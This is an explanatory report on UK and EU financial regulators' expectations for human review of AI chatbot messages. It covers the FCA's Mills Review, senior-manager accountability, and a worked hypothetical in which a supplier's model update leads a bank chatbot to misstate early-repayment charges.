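Reducing human review can create a duty to disclose. A firm that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it as AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A bank's public commentary on interest rates might fall under this rule. If an economist reads only one piece in 50, the other 49 probably need a label.

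### What the European financial authorities expect

In the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the national supervisors of investment services, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates those of banks.

ESMA's main text on the subject is a May 2024 public statement on AI in retail investment services. The statement holds a firm's management body responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. In it, ESMA warns about staff and clients relying too heavily on AI, expects firms to test and monitor these systems, and reminds firms that they must still act in clients' best interests. The statement doesn't specify what share of AI-written messages a person should read. An EU investment firm therefore has more freedom than a Hong Kong broker to send a chatbot's recommendation unread, but it still breaks the suitability rules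 if the recommendation is unsuitable.

The EBA has focused more on lending. In November 2025 it published a comparison of the AI Act with EU banking law, and found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines. It had already told banks, in its 2020 guidelines on loan origination, to understand any automated models they use for credit decisions, check the quality of the output and have procedures for overriding the models.

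Counting overrides helps a bank estimate how often a person would have reached a different decision in the files nobody read. If underwriters at the bank in the example overrode the AI in eight of the 100 files they read, and the sample was random, a person would probably have decided differently for about 390 of the 4,900 customers whose files nobody read.

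## The Mills Review's forecast of staff who only observe

Under EU and UK data protection law, a lender's duties depend on whether a person took a meaningful part in a decision. In his July 2026 review for the FCA, Mills describes a possible future in which people take part in far fewer decisions. He thinks that by 2030 AI could handle some customers' requests from start to finish, while staff look only at quality checks and complaints. His review is probably the most detailed account of that future from any financial supervisor.

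### Who wrote the review, and on what evidence

Sheldon Mills was an executive director of the FCA when its Board asked him to lead the review. He had helped build the Consumer Duty, so he was partly judging his own work when he concluded that the Duty could cope with AI. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) noted that MPs had criticised regulators before the review appeared.

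Mills gathered views through an engagement paper that was open for four weeks in January and February 2026. Firms, trade bodies, consumer groups, technology providers and others sent 140 written responses. He also drew on meetings, eight focus groups and a survey of 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts, which Yonder Consulting ran in April.

The recommendations don't bind the FCA. Its press release says there are seven for the Board and Executive "to consider". In the release, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, thanks Mills for his report but doesn't promise to adopt any of them. A bank therefore can't cite the review as permission to stop reading its chatbot's answers. The review may still shape what the FCA does next, and Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* calls it probably one of the most consequential reviews of its kind.

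### From operator to observer

Mills uses a five-level scale from a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues on AI agents, with each level named after what the person does. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) describes the scale as a way to frame how far AI may displace human judgement. The middle column of the table gives examples from the review, and the last column applies the scale to the hypothetical customer who wants to repay her loan early.

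| The person's role | Example from the review | The early-repayment request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | An adviser uses AI to draft a suitability letter | An employee asks AI to summarise the loan agreement, then writes the reply |
| 2. Collaborator | A customer and a chatbot build a budget together | The employee and the AI work out the cost of repaying together |
| 3. Consultant | AI compares products across the market and recommends one, and an adviser signs off | AI recommends what to tell the customer, and the employee decides |
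| 4. Approver | An AI agent switches a customer's savings, and she authorises each step | AI prepares the reply and the repayment, and the employee approves both |
| 5. Observer | AI resolves service requests, and people review quality checks and complaints | AI replies, takes the payment and closes the loan, and the employee may see the case later |

Employees who approve communications before they are sent are approvers in the Mills Review's terms. Employees who review by exception are also approvers, because the Mills Review's category includes people who see only the riskier steps. If a bank relies on sampling and outcome monitoring instead, its staff are observers.

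Mills doesn't expect every task to reach the last level. He thinks firms are likely to keep human approval for tasks such as complex complaints and disputed transactions.

The person the scale refers to isn't always a member of staff, which makes the scale less useful for judging error detection. When the AI agent switches a customer's savings, the customer approves the switch. She can say whether she wants to move her money, but she probably can't tell whether the agent has missed an exit fee. A bank could truthfully say that a human approves every step even if nobody at the bank has checked anything.

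The same problem affects the chatbot's answers. A diagram in the review places explaining an account's features at the operator level, because the customer asks and the AI responds. If the bank instead classifies answers by its own staff's involvement, an answer that no employee reads belongs at the observer level, the opposite end of the scale. The bank should use this staff-based classification to judge whether anyone will notice a mistake.

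Mills also distinguishes autonomy from automation. He says that adding AI to a bank's already automated loan assessments has little effect on autonomy because the employee's role stays the same. That is consistent, but adding AI can still make errors much harder to find. Staff can read a rule that refuses anyone with two missed payments, whereas a model that weighs hundreds of details may refuse people for reasons nobody at the bank has considered.

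### Which rules come under strain, and when

The Mills Review concludes overall that the UK's regulatory framework remains sound. A table in the review rates five parts of the framework at each level of the scale. The two most relevant to messages that staff don't read are the Senior Managers Regime, which holds named executives responsible, and the Consumer Duty.

| The person's role | Senior Managers Regime | Consumer Duty |
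|---|---|---|
| Operator | Works, because people directly oversee each task | Works, because firms can show good outcomes by established methods |
| Collaborator | Works | Works |
| Consultant | Works, but people may need to challenge the AI effectively | Works, but personalised offers raise questions about fair value and suitability |
| Approver | Responsibility is clear, but oversight is harder | Consent, understanding and fair value are harder to show |
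| Observer | Pressure point: meaningful human control is hard to show | Pressure point: outcomes are hard to show, and the existing form of consent may not be enough |

At the observer level, Mills says, accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise". The Law Commission has confirmed that an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and responsibility stays with the firm and its executives. But an executive can no longer point to who approved each reply and what they saw, as she could when staff approved replies before they went out. If the AI resolves 50,000 requests a day by itself, and its supplier updates the model during the week, she may struggle to show that anyone had real control over a particular reply. She still has to show that she took reasonable steps to prevent a breach.

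The Consumer Duty covers a firm's products and services, prices, whether customers understand what they are told, and the support they receive. It specifies results more than methods, so a firm may be able to comply without having a person read each message, though proving the results is difficult. The Mills Review warns that customers' understanding becomes uncertain when AI makes thousands of small decisions for them, and that they may lose money before they notice.

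Suppose an AI agent manages spare cash for 200,000 customers. Every day it leaves £2,000 of each customer's money in an account that pays one percentage point less interest than another available account. A reviewer who opens one day's decision for one customer sees a loss of about 5p, which hardly looks like an error. Over a year, each customer loses £20, and all the customers together lose £4 million. The bank would find the problem quickly if it compared the interest customers earned with the best rate available to them.

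Outcome monitoring works better than reading for losses like these, so the observer level isn't always worse for customers. But while a bank can calculate the interest a customer missed, it can't tell from her balance whether she understood what she had allowed the agent to do. Mills doubts that consent given once, at the start, is enough for an agent that keeps acting.

Other parts of the framework come under strain earlier. The Mills Review forecasts that the rules on operational resilience, which are meant to keep important services running, will become more complex to apply at the operator level because many firms already depend on a few AI suppliers. More human review wouldn't fix that. When a supplier's model goes down, every bank that uses it is affected, however many answers its staff read.

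The review's ratings for the first three levels look too generous. They depend on a person close to the work noticing when the AI is wrong, which the experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt. An adviser who signs 30 AI-drafted suitability letters in an afternoon is formally an operator, but may check no more than an observer would. Mills warns about overloaded reviewers elsewhere in the review, but the table doesn't reflect this because it ranks arrangements by the person's formal role, not by how carefully they check.

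### What a firm has to specify about the person in the loop

Having a person "in the loop" isn't enough for Mills, who lists five things that a firm needs to make clear:

- the task the person has to do
- the information they get to see
- the points at which they can step in
- how the firm records their objections
- how a problem reaches someone more senior

In the loan example, a weak arrangement would have a reviewer look over the chatbot's drafts and correct any problems. A bank that followed the five points might instead tell the reviewer to compare every answer about charges with the customer's agreement, and show the agreement beside the draft. The reviewer could hold the reply until they had finished checking it. They would record each correction and its cause. If they found the same mistake three times in a day, a named manager would have to decide whether to stop the chatbot from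 answering questions on that subject.

The list is just as useful for observers, because it shows how little some of them can do. A reviewer who sees a reply a week after the customer does can only help remedy a mistake. A firm that writes this down will find it harder to present that reviewer as a safeguard against the mistake happening in the first place.

A firm also needs to measure how many errors its reviewer catches, for instance by planting some, but the list doesn't require this. A firm could specify all five points and still have a reviewer who misses four errors in ten.

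### Continuous monitoring and manual sampling

Mills suggests that firms could monitor activity continuously "instead of relying only on periodic review, manual sampling or fixed workflow rules". The word "only" means that monitoring could supplement sampling without replacing it. He thinks monitoring could help firms step in sooner when customers get into difficulty, new kinds of fraud appear, or a product starts to cause harm. He also wants firms to keep validating their models after launch by watching for drift, declining performance and unusual results.

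Using a second AI system to choose which answers staff review could greatly increase the number of errors they find. Suppose this system reads all 100,000 answers that the hypothetical chatbot gives in a month, flags 60% of the 100 wrong ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It produces 60 correct flags and about 2,000 false ones, which take a reviewer about 34 hours to check at a minute each. If the reviewer recognises six in ten of the flagged errors, the bank finds 36 a month. If the same reviewer instead reads a random sample of 500 answers a month, which takes a little over eight hours, they find about one error every three months. The reviewer therefore finds nearly 30 times as many errors per hour by checking flagged answers.

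These rates are invented, and a worse monitor would narrow the gap. The bank also can't learn the monitor's true rates from its flags alone, because the 40 wrong answers it missed are unflagged, like the correct ones. Reviewers have to read some of the answers the monitor passed, either chosen at random or planted as tests. Sampling therefore remains useful even when software checks every answer, because reviewers can use it to test the monitor as well as the chatbot.

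### What the third recommendation would have the FCA do

Most of this leads to the third of the review's seven recommendations, which is that the FCA consider monitoring the move towards more autonomous AI and adapting its framework. Mills lists five actions:

- track how firms move along the scale, including where AI acts for firms or customers
- clarify how the Consumer Duty, the Senior Managers Regime and governance expectations apply to AI
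- strengthen expectations about how firms show their results and their control over AI systems
- use evidence from supervision to decide when the framework needs more explicit interpretation or further change
- make the FCA's own policy and rule-making respond faster

The third action would affect unread messages most. Firms would have to monitor how their systems behave, keep testing them in live use, detect when they go outside expected limits, and act on what they find. It would not require a person to read a fixed share of messages. If the FCA adopted this action, a bank that wanted to review fewer answers would have to show that its other controls work.

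Mills thinks the FCA can do all this within the existing framework, with expectations in proportion to autonomy and risk. He sets no deadline for it, though he suggests completing a separate review of which AI services the FCA should regulate within three to six months. He also says that some rules will need to change once systems move beyond the approver level, but he doesn't define how the FCA would measure when that has happened. The share of client messages that staff read before they are sent would be a reasonable start. Firms could report it easily, and the FCA would see human review declining long before complaints revealed it.

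Mills also recommends that the FCA use AI to spot patterns across firms, noting that when a widely used model changes, each firm may see only a signal too weak to prompt action. Suppose 20 banks use the same model, which starts to make a new mistake in one answer in 1,000, and each bank samples 500 answers a month. Each month, about 12 banks find no errors, and most of the others find a single error that could easily pass for a one-off. Together they find about ten errors, enough to suggest a common cause. To spot such patterns, the FCA would need timely, structured data from firms.

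However, Mills recommends that the FCA's own use of AI go as far as the approver level but not the observer level, so that human supervisors remain responsible for key decisions. A decision to investigate a bank matters more than most replies to customers, so banks don't necessarily need the same limit. But the recommendation suggests that Mills considers human approval worthwhile when a mistake would be serious.

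### How much of this is a forecast

The review's best evidence is about how firms use AI now, and it shows people still closely involved. Mills found that staff were mostly operators or collaborators in firms' first uses of AI. In software development, his example of where firms have gone further, programmers act as consultants or approvers. The examples of observers in customer service illustrate what could happen rather than what named firms do. The Bank of England's survey also found that very few firms had AI agents that work largely alone.

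The case for rapid change rests partly on the length of task that AI can complete alone. Mills cites research by the evaluation group METR, which found that this length had doubled roughly every seven months, and faster more recently. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) has since put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so his expectation that capability would keep rising looks cautious, if anything. But METR's figures are mostly for software tasks that a model completes half the time, and no bank could let a chatbot answer questions about charges with that success rate. A bank that wants to stop reading messages needs AI with a very low error rate, which is a different achievement from completing long tasks.

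The survey is weaker support. It found that 36% of adults would definitely or probably use AI that makes recommendations about their finances, 30% would use AI that acts with their permission each time, and 20% would use AI that acts on its own within goals they set. Respondents were reacting to imagined products, and people often don't do what they tell a survey they would. The questions were also about handing over one's own financial tasks, and somebody who would let an AI agent move her savings may still expect her bank to check what its chatbot tells her about a loan. Two-thirds of respondents worried about a lack of protection if something went wrong, and 24% said nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services.

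The strain table gives Mills's judgement, based on the written responses and not on measurements, of how rules would apply to systems that few firms run. He reports that no firm argued for changing the accountability model in the Senior Managers Regime. That is useful evidence that firms can work under the model today, but most of them haven't tried the observer level, so little can be inferred about it.

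Mills acknowledges much of this uncertainty. He writes that the scale isn't a prediction that all financial services will become fully autonomous, and that full autonomy seems unlikely to suit the current framework or public attitudes in the UK. The review is most useful as a conditional argument that if firms reduce their staff to observers, they will struggle to prove that they were in control and that customers were well served.

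### How firms and critics replied

In *'An essential guiding light for firms'*, Sanders (2026) reported that the industry broadly welcomed the review, with some warnings that regulators and firms needed to stay aligned. Wealth managers and advisers particularly liked the parts about making advice cheaper, according to Investment Week's *FCA's AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026). Cheaper advice depends partly on advisers spending less time on each client, which is the same change that raises worries about oversight.

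The industry body TheCityUK had already sent Mills a submission based on the views of retail banks, insurers, investment platforms and wealth managers. The submission, *FCA Review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, calls for "tolerance of inevitable error" and for supervisors to look at overall risks and benefits, governance and how well firms put mistakes right.

This argument is reasonable up to a point. Human reviewers make mistakes too, as FINRA's checks on US brokers' messages suggest. But a supervisor can't apply an error tolerance without a number, and the right number may depend on the subject. One wrong answer in 1,000 may be acceptable for branch opening hours but not for early repayment charges. The argument is also much stronger for a bank that finds and compensates affected customers than for one that waits for complaints.

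TheCityUK also says that human review should complement other controls, including deterministic safeguards, which are fixed checks that always treat the same input the same way. In the loan case, software could check a quoted charge against the account record, as it can check a balance, but only if the bank holds the charge in a form that software can read.

In *The Mills Review*, the credit-risk consultancy Jaywing calls Mills's review a smart long-term plan but objects that it leaves traditional lenders carrying the risk for technology they don't control. Many respondents had told Mills the same thing about models from outside suppliers. The objection is fair, but moving responsibility to the supplier would leave customers with a harder claim against a company they have never dealt with. Lenders also decide which tasks to give a model and how much of its output to read, so they control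 more of the risk than the objection implies.

Critics have been less patient with the lack of practical guidance. In *As the regulator plays catch-up, should advisers race towards AI's cutting edge?*, Goodwin (2026), who runs an advice firm, saw the review as "tangible evidence" that the FCA was behind. The law firm Slaughter and May considered the framework broadly suitable, but the open question for the firm was what happens when there is no longer a human in the loop (*What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*).

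Firms don't agree on how much guidance they want. Some of TheCityUK's members asked for worked examples of how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to particular uses of AI. Others feared that even non-binding examples would come to be treated as rules. Both have a point, but the need for examples seems more pressing for messages that staff don't read. Without examples, a cautious bank may read far more than it needs to, and a careless one can claim that a tiny sample is enough.

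The FCA had promised to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026, and TLT, in *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, expected them to set clearer benchmarks. The FCA published them in October as *AI in financial services* (2026). In *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026), the lawyer David Rundle argued that the findings did little to clarify what the FCA expects.

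## What a UK senior manager must show when most messages go unread

A UK bank can be at fault for its chatbot's misleading answers even if none of its executives are. Under the Senior Managers Regime, the FCA can penalise an executive for the bank's breach only if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. If staff read 500 of the chatbot's 100,000 answers a month, her defence depends on why the bank chose 500 and on what it did when other evidence pointed to a problem.

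### Who answers for the chatbot

The regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers insurers and most other firms the FCA authorises. Before taking a senior role, an executive needs approval from the FCA or the PRA. She also has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business she manages. Banks keep a map showing how these statements fit together.

Senior managers' statements of responsibilities can easily omit a chatbot. The head of lending is responsible for loans, the chief operating officer for technology and the head of compliance for checking messages. If no statement mentions the chatbot, each manager can say the others were responsible for it. That may not help them, because the FCA also considers how the bank ran in practice and can hold more than one manager responsible for the same activity.

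The FCA once consulted on requiring firms to give one senior manager specific responsibility for AI, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*. The FCA has since kept to its policy of not writing AI-specific rules. A sensible bank would still name the chatbot in a senior manager's statement of responsibilities.

### When the bank's breach becomes the manager's fault

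Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA has to establish three things before it can penalise a manager for a breach by her firm:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- she was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred
- she didn't take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing

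The burden of proof is on the FCA. Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make bank managers prove they had acted reasonably. But in practice, a manager without records will struggle to answer the FCA's evidence.

The FCA's policy is to ask what a competent manager would have done at the time, without hindsight. It considers what the manager under review knew or should have known, how well she oversaw the people she delegated to, and whether she took expert advice when she needed it. Separate conduct rules require her to take reasonable steps to control her part of the business effectively. The FCA can fine a manager who falls short or ban her from the industry.

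### A wrong answer to 400 customers

In a hypothetical case set in 2027, a bank's chatbot runs on an outside supplier's model. The bank's loan agreements let customers make small extra payments for free, but repaying the whole loan early costs £180. On 1 March the supplier updates the model, and the chatbot starts telling some customers that full early repayment is free too.

The chatbot gives this wrong answer to 100 customers a month until the end of June. Each month a reviewer reads 500 of its 100,000 answers, picked at random, and finds nothing wrong. In April six customers complain about an unexpected charge, and the complaints team gives each of them a goodwill refund without asking why they thought repayment was free. At the end of June a call-centre employee notices that several callers have quoted the chatbot, and the bank discovers the mistake. By then 260 of the 400 customers have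 repaid their loans.

The bank's debt to its customers, its own breach and the manager's fault depend on different tests.

| | What decides it | The 400 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's complaint | What is fair and reasonable in her case | The bank will probably have to compensate those who lost money, even if its checks were good |
| A breach by the bank | Whether it acted as a prudent firm would to deliver good outcomes | Arguable in March, much harder to defend after the April complaints |
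| Fault by the manager | Whether she took reasonable steps in her position | Depends on what she set up, what she should have known and what she did |

### What the bank owes its customers

An early ruling on a chatbot's mistake involved Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

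Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

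The decision doesn't bind UK courts, or even other Canadian ones. But English law also allows claims for careless statements that people reasonably rely on, so a UK bank would be unwise to defend itself by blaming its chatbot or pointing to the correct charge in the loan agreement. There doesn't seem to be a comparable ruling against a UK bank yet, partly because a customer who has lost £180 is unlikely to sue. She can complain to the bank, which normally has eight weeks to reply, and then take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

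The bank could refund £180 to each of the 260 customers who repaid, at a total cost of £46,800, and invite those with larger losses to come forward. This would be quicker than investigating every case, but some customers would receive more than they lost. For example, a customer who saved £1,700 in interest by repaying would probably have done so even if the chatbot had mentioned the charge. For others £180 would be too little, such as a customer who gave up interest on a savings account to find the money.

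The other 140 customers haven't lost anything yet, so the bank needs to correct the answer before they act on it. Under the Consumer Duty, a firm that finds it has caused foreseeable harm must take appropriate action to put it right, including for customers who haven't complained. Those customers can't sue the bank for breaching the Duty, so they depend largely on the FCA and the ombudsman.

A customer who got the same wrong answer from a general-purpose chatbot would be worse off, because the FCA says such chatbots fall outside its remit. Only 40% of the 5,026 adults in the survey Mills used recognised that someone who took investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool would have no formal recourse, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

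### Whether 500 answers were enough

The four clean samples don't show that the reviewer was careless. Even a reviewer who notices every error had about a 14% chance of seeing none in four months, and one who notices six in ten had about a 30% chance. Clean samples of that size are also poor evidence that the chatbot was accurate, and the manager needs to show that she understood this when she approved them.

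If the only record of a senior manager's decision to check 500 answers is a line in the minutes saying that one reviewer can read that many in a day or so, it doesn't show that anyone asked what the sample could detect. Staff time is a legitimate consideration, but she would be in a much stronger position with a short paper, written before launch, explaining what 500 random answers could detect and what the bank was doing about the rare mistakes they would often miss. She can delegate the arithmetic, but only to someone competent, and she must ask sensible questions about the result.

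The failure to test the model update that introduced the mistake is probably a bigger problem for her than the sample. The bank could keep a list of 200 questions with known answers and put them to the chatbot after every update. A few differently worded questions about full repayment would have had a good chance of exposing the mistake on 1 March, before any customer saw it. Increasing the monthly sample to 1,000 while letting updates go live untested would have cost more and been less effective.

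### The complaints in April

Six complaints are few for a large bank, but all six were about the same charge, which the customers had believed did not exist. If the bank had asked why they believed this and, at the end of April, stopped the chatbot from answering questions about early repayment, 200 of the 400 customers would not have received the wrong answer.

The manager may truthfully say that nobody told her about the complaints. This is a reasonable defence if she had arranged for complaints about charges to reach the people who monitor the chatbot and the complaints team failed to follow the procedure, but a weak one if she had made no such arrangement. A bank that reads one answer in 200 relies heavily on complaints to find its mistakes, so a competent manager would make sure someone compared the complaints with the sampled answers.

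If she did know about the complaints and replied that the samples were clean, her position is even worse, because by April the bank had direct evidence of a problem that its sample was too small to rule out.

### Logs and the power to stop

The bank needs the text of its conversations to find the 400 customers. If about 2,000 answers a month concern early repayment, staff have 8,000 to search, which takes 133 hours at a minute each. Software can narrow the search. The bank also needs to know when the mistake began, and if it didn't record which version of the model was running, it may have to search much further back than March.

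The manager needs different records, which show who approved the sample, which reports she received and what she decided after reading them. She may need them for a long time, because the FCA can begin a case against a senior manager up to six years after it learns of the misconduct.

She should also be able to show that somebody could have stopped the chatbot. Turning it off completely would leave tens of thousands of customers without answers, and staff might hesitate to do that over six complaints. Blocking one subject is much easier. If staff had to answer 2,000 early-repayment questions a month themselves, at ten minutes each, the work would take about 11 hours a day, or roughly two people. A manager who has decided in advance who can block a subject and on what evidence, and has tested the process, has a good answer if the FCA asks why the mistake lasted until June. If only the supplier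 can block a subject, she needs to know how quickly it will act at a weekend.

### Where the supplier stands

The supplier's update caused the mistake, but the bank still has to compensate its customers. It may be able to recover some of the cost under its contract with the supplier. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA's view is that AI doesn't reduce senior managers' accountability, even when a firm outsources the system.

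The closest UK precedent for the manager is TSB's failed move to a new, ordinary computer system. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers to a platform built by a sister company, SABIS, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. The FCA and PRA fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the PRA fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the outsourcing adequately. Part of the PRA's criticism was that TSB hadn't obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready.

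The manager of the chatbot could face similar criticism if she accepted the supplier's statement that its update was safe. She can't inspect the model, and Foot Anstey warns that such systems may be too opaque for firms to demonstrate compliance. But she can insist on notice of updates, test each one before customers see it and keep the previous version available. If the supplier refuses all three, she can keep the chatbot away from questions about charges. The supplier is more to blame if it secretly changed the model after promising not to. In that case, the manager's best evidence is the contract term and some sign that she checked whether the supplier was keeping to it.

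If the mistake had come from an outdated price list that the bank gave the chatbot, the senior manager could hardly blame the supplier. WilmerHale lists outdated data as a source of enforcement risk.

### The FCA's examples of good practice

The manager in the 2027 case could have consulted examples of good practice and areas for improvement that the FCA published on 19 October 2026 and updated on 1 December. The FCA drew them from its contact with the industry, its supervisory work and the programmes in which it helps firms test AI. According to a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), they cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

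EconoTimes reported that the examples introduce no new requirements, so they don't oblige a bank to have staff read any particular share of messages. The examples cover testing results across customer groups, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruptions.

Testing by group, like targeted sampling by subject, can reveal errors that a random sample would probably miss, such as mistakes concentrated in a translation feature that few customers use.

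In May 2025, after two pilot projects with language models, the FCA published research concluding that checking their output takes both human judgement and automated tools, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025). If software checks the charges that the chatbot quotes, reviewers can spend their time on what software can't judge, such as whether an explanation would mislead someone struggling with debt. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone argued that controls should vary with how AI is used, and that they matter most where it informs decisions with serious financial consequences for customers.

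O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA also sees a risk in depending too heavily on suppliers. A bank could partly address this by ensuring its staff can take over if the supplier's model fails. The manager needs the same backup if she has to stop the chatbot.

The examples aren't rules, but a manager who ignored a published warning about her exact problem would find it harder to show that she took reasonable steps. Latham & Watkins expects more scrutiny and advises firms to compare each AI use with the examples. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* warned of enforcement over failings that the FCA had detected at more than 200 firms. Those failings may not have involved wrong answers to customers, so the figure is better evidence of the FCA's interest than of how often chatbots mislead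 people.

The FCA also wants to hear about more mistakes. Its data chief introduced the examples in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), and EconoTimes reported her view that major incident reporting should include significant AI failures and near misses. It isn't clear whether £46,800 in wrongly expected charges would count as significant, but the manager would be wise to report it anyway, since the conduct rules already require her to disclose anything the FCA would reasonably expect to know.

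### The reminder about AI agents

On 24 November the FCA set out its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the central message is that regulatory obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers. The FCA also warned that agents could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, highlighted the FCA's demand that firms communicate transparently.

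As with a broker's agent that makes trades, review may come too late to prevent harm. If an agent had answered the question, taken the money and closed the loan in one conversation, every affected customer might have paid before the bank could warn them. A reasonable manager would therefore require the agent to look up the charge in the loan record and show it to the customer before taking payment.

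Responsibility is less clear when the customer uses her own AI agent. Suppose her AI assistant asks the bank's chatbot about early repayment and then repays the loan for her. If the chatbot gave the wrong answer, the bank is in much the same position as before. If the chatbot was right and the assistant misread it, the bank has a good defence, provided it kept a record of the conversation. Rusu said in October that the FCA would work with the industry, other regulators and leading AI developers on a framework covering agents' identity, the authority customers delegate to them and who is accountable, but the FCA gave no deadline.

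### Do managers need more guidance?

One argument that existing duties are enough is that the "reasonable steps" test can apply to any technology, because it depends on the manager's circumstances. A rule that staff must read a fixed number of messages would require too many checks for a chatbot that gives opening hours and too few for one that discusses pensions. According to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025), Rusu told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the FCA didn't intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules" and would instead build oversight of AI into its current standards.

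Many firms considered existing governance and the Senior Managers Regime sufficient for the risks of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023), the Bank of England's summary of responses to a discussion paper it issued with the FCA. This evidence is dated because the discussion paper came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and respondents were probably thinking mostly of models that score loans or detect fraud. Firms also have an interest in avoiding new duties.

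In January 2026, the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The law firm Latham & Watkins says firms have found it hard to apply the existing framework to new and untested uses of AI. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, counted five bodies that had produced material on AI in financial services within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal powers.

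The October examples were the FCA's main response to the committee, though Rundle thought they clarified little. Before the examples appeared, TheCityUK had reported that its members particularly wanted clarity about long supply chains and unregulated technology companies. Some members insisted that any clarification should respond to problems firms could demonstrate.

The hypothetical case suggests that both sides are partly right. The manager doesn't need guidance to know that someone should investigate six similar complaints, that the bank should test a model before and after an update, and that somebody must be able to stop it. If she failed to arrange this, uncertainty about the rules would be a poor excuse. But suppose she had arranged it all, no one had complained, and the mistake had still gone unnoticed for four months because the bank read 500 answers instead of 3,000. Reasonable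 experts could disagree about whether 500 was enough, and she can't find out in advance which of them the FCA would agree with.

Enforcement could eventually settle the point, but Abarca's fine came five years after TSB's failed migration. If a chatbot case took as long, managers would have no precedent for choosing their samples until the early 2030s. The FCA could help much sooner by publishing a few worked cases with sample sizes and saying whether it would consider the manager's steps reasonable in each. It could include a sample size that was adequate for one chatbot but inadequate for another, to discourage firms from treating the numbers as rules.

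## Bank of England, FSB and IOSCO proposals for controls beyond human review

The bank in the 2027 case would probably have found the chatbot's mistake in March if it had read 3,000 answers a month instead of 500, but customers would already have seen the mistake. In 2026 some officials and industry experts questioned whether checking individual answers can be the main safeguard. Most of the alternatives they discussed are controls on the system around the model, such as software that looks up a charge before any money moves.

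### Doubts about the human in the loop

The Bank of England and the FCA run the AI Consortium, where people from banks, insurers, technology companies and universities discuss AI in finance. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members said in February 2026 that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt AI agents and move them from the back office into the market. One member thought errors could become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor the parts of a system in real time, as well as its outputs. According to the June minutes, members observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, although this may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more use of wargaming, in which people simulate a crisis to see how the system and its operators cope.

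According to the minutes, these members' views don't represent those of the Bank, the FCA or the members' employers, and nobody should read them as a sign of future rules. The Consortium also meets under the Chatham House Rule, so readers can't tell whether a doubt came from a bank that had tried human review or from a company that sells an alternative. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, rightly attributed the February doubts to industry participants. The co-chairs said in June that they would combine the Consortium's work into a final publication later in the year.

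In May 2026 Risk.net reported that officials consider human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and think firms should make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process. The subheading of *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* originally attributed this view to executives of the Bank of England and IOSCO, the international body of securities supervisors. A later version still names the Bank of England but replaces IOSCO with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), probably as a correction.

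The officials' argument is convincing for rare errors, which a reviewer seldom sees and often misses. But making an executive responsible for the whole process doesn't by itself prevent wrong answers, so the executive still has to choose controls that prevent them.

### The FSB's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, but it can't bind anyone. Its consultation report of 10 June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, offers firms a "menu" of 12 practices rather than a standard. Four concern the whole organisation: strategy, accountability, risk management and the ability to adapt. The other eight concern each use of AI: assessing its risk, choosing the technology, managing data, explaining outputs, monitoring performance, human oversight, cybersecurity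 and outside suppliers.

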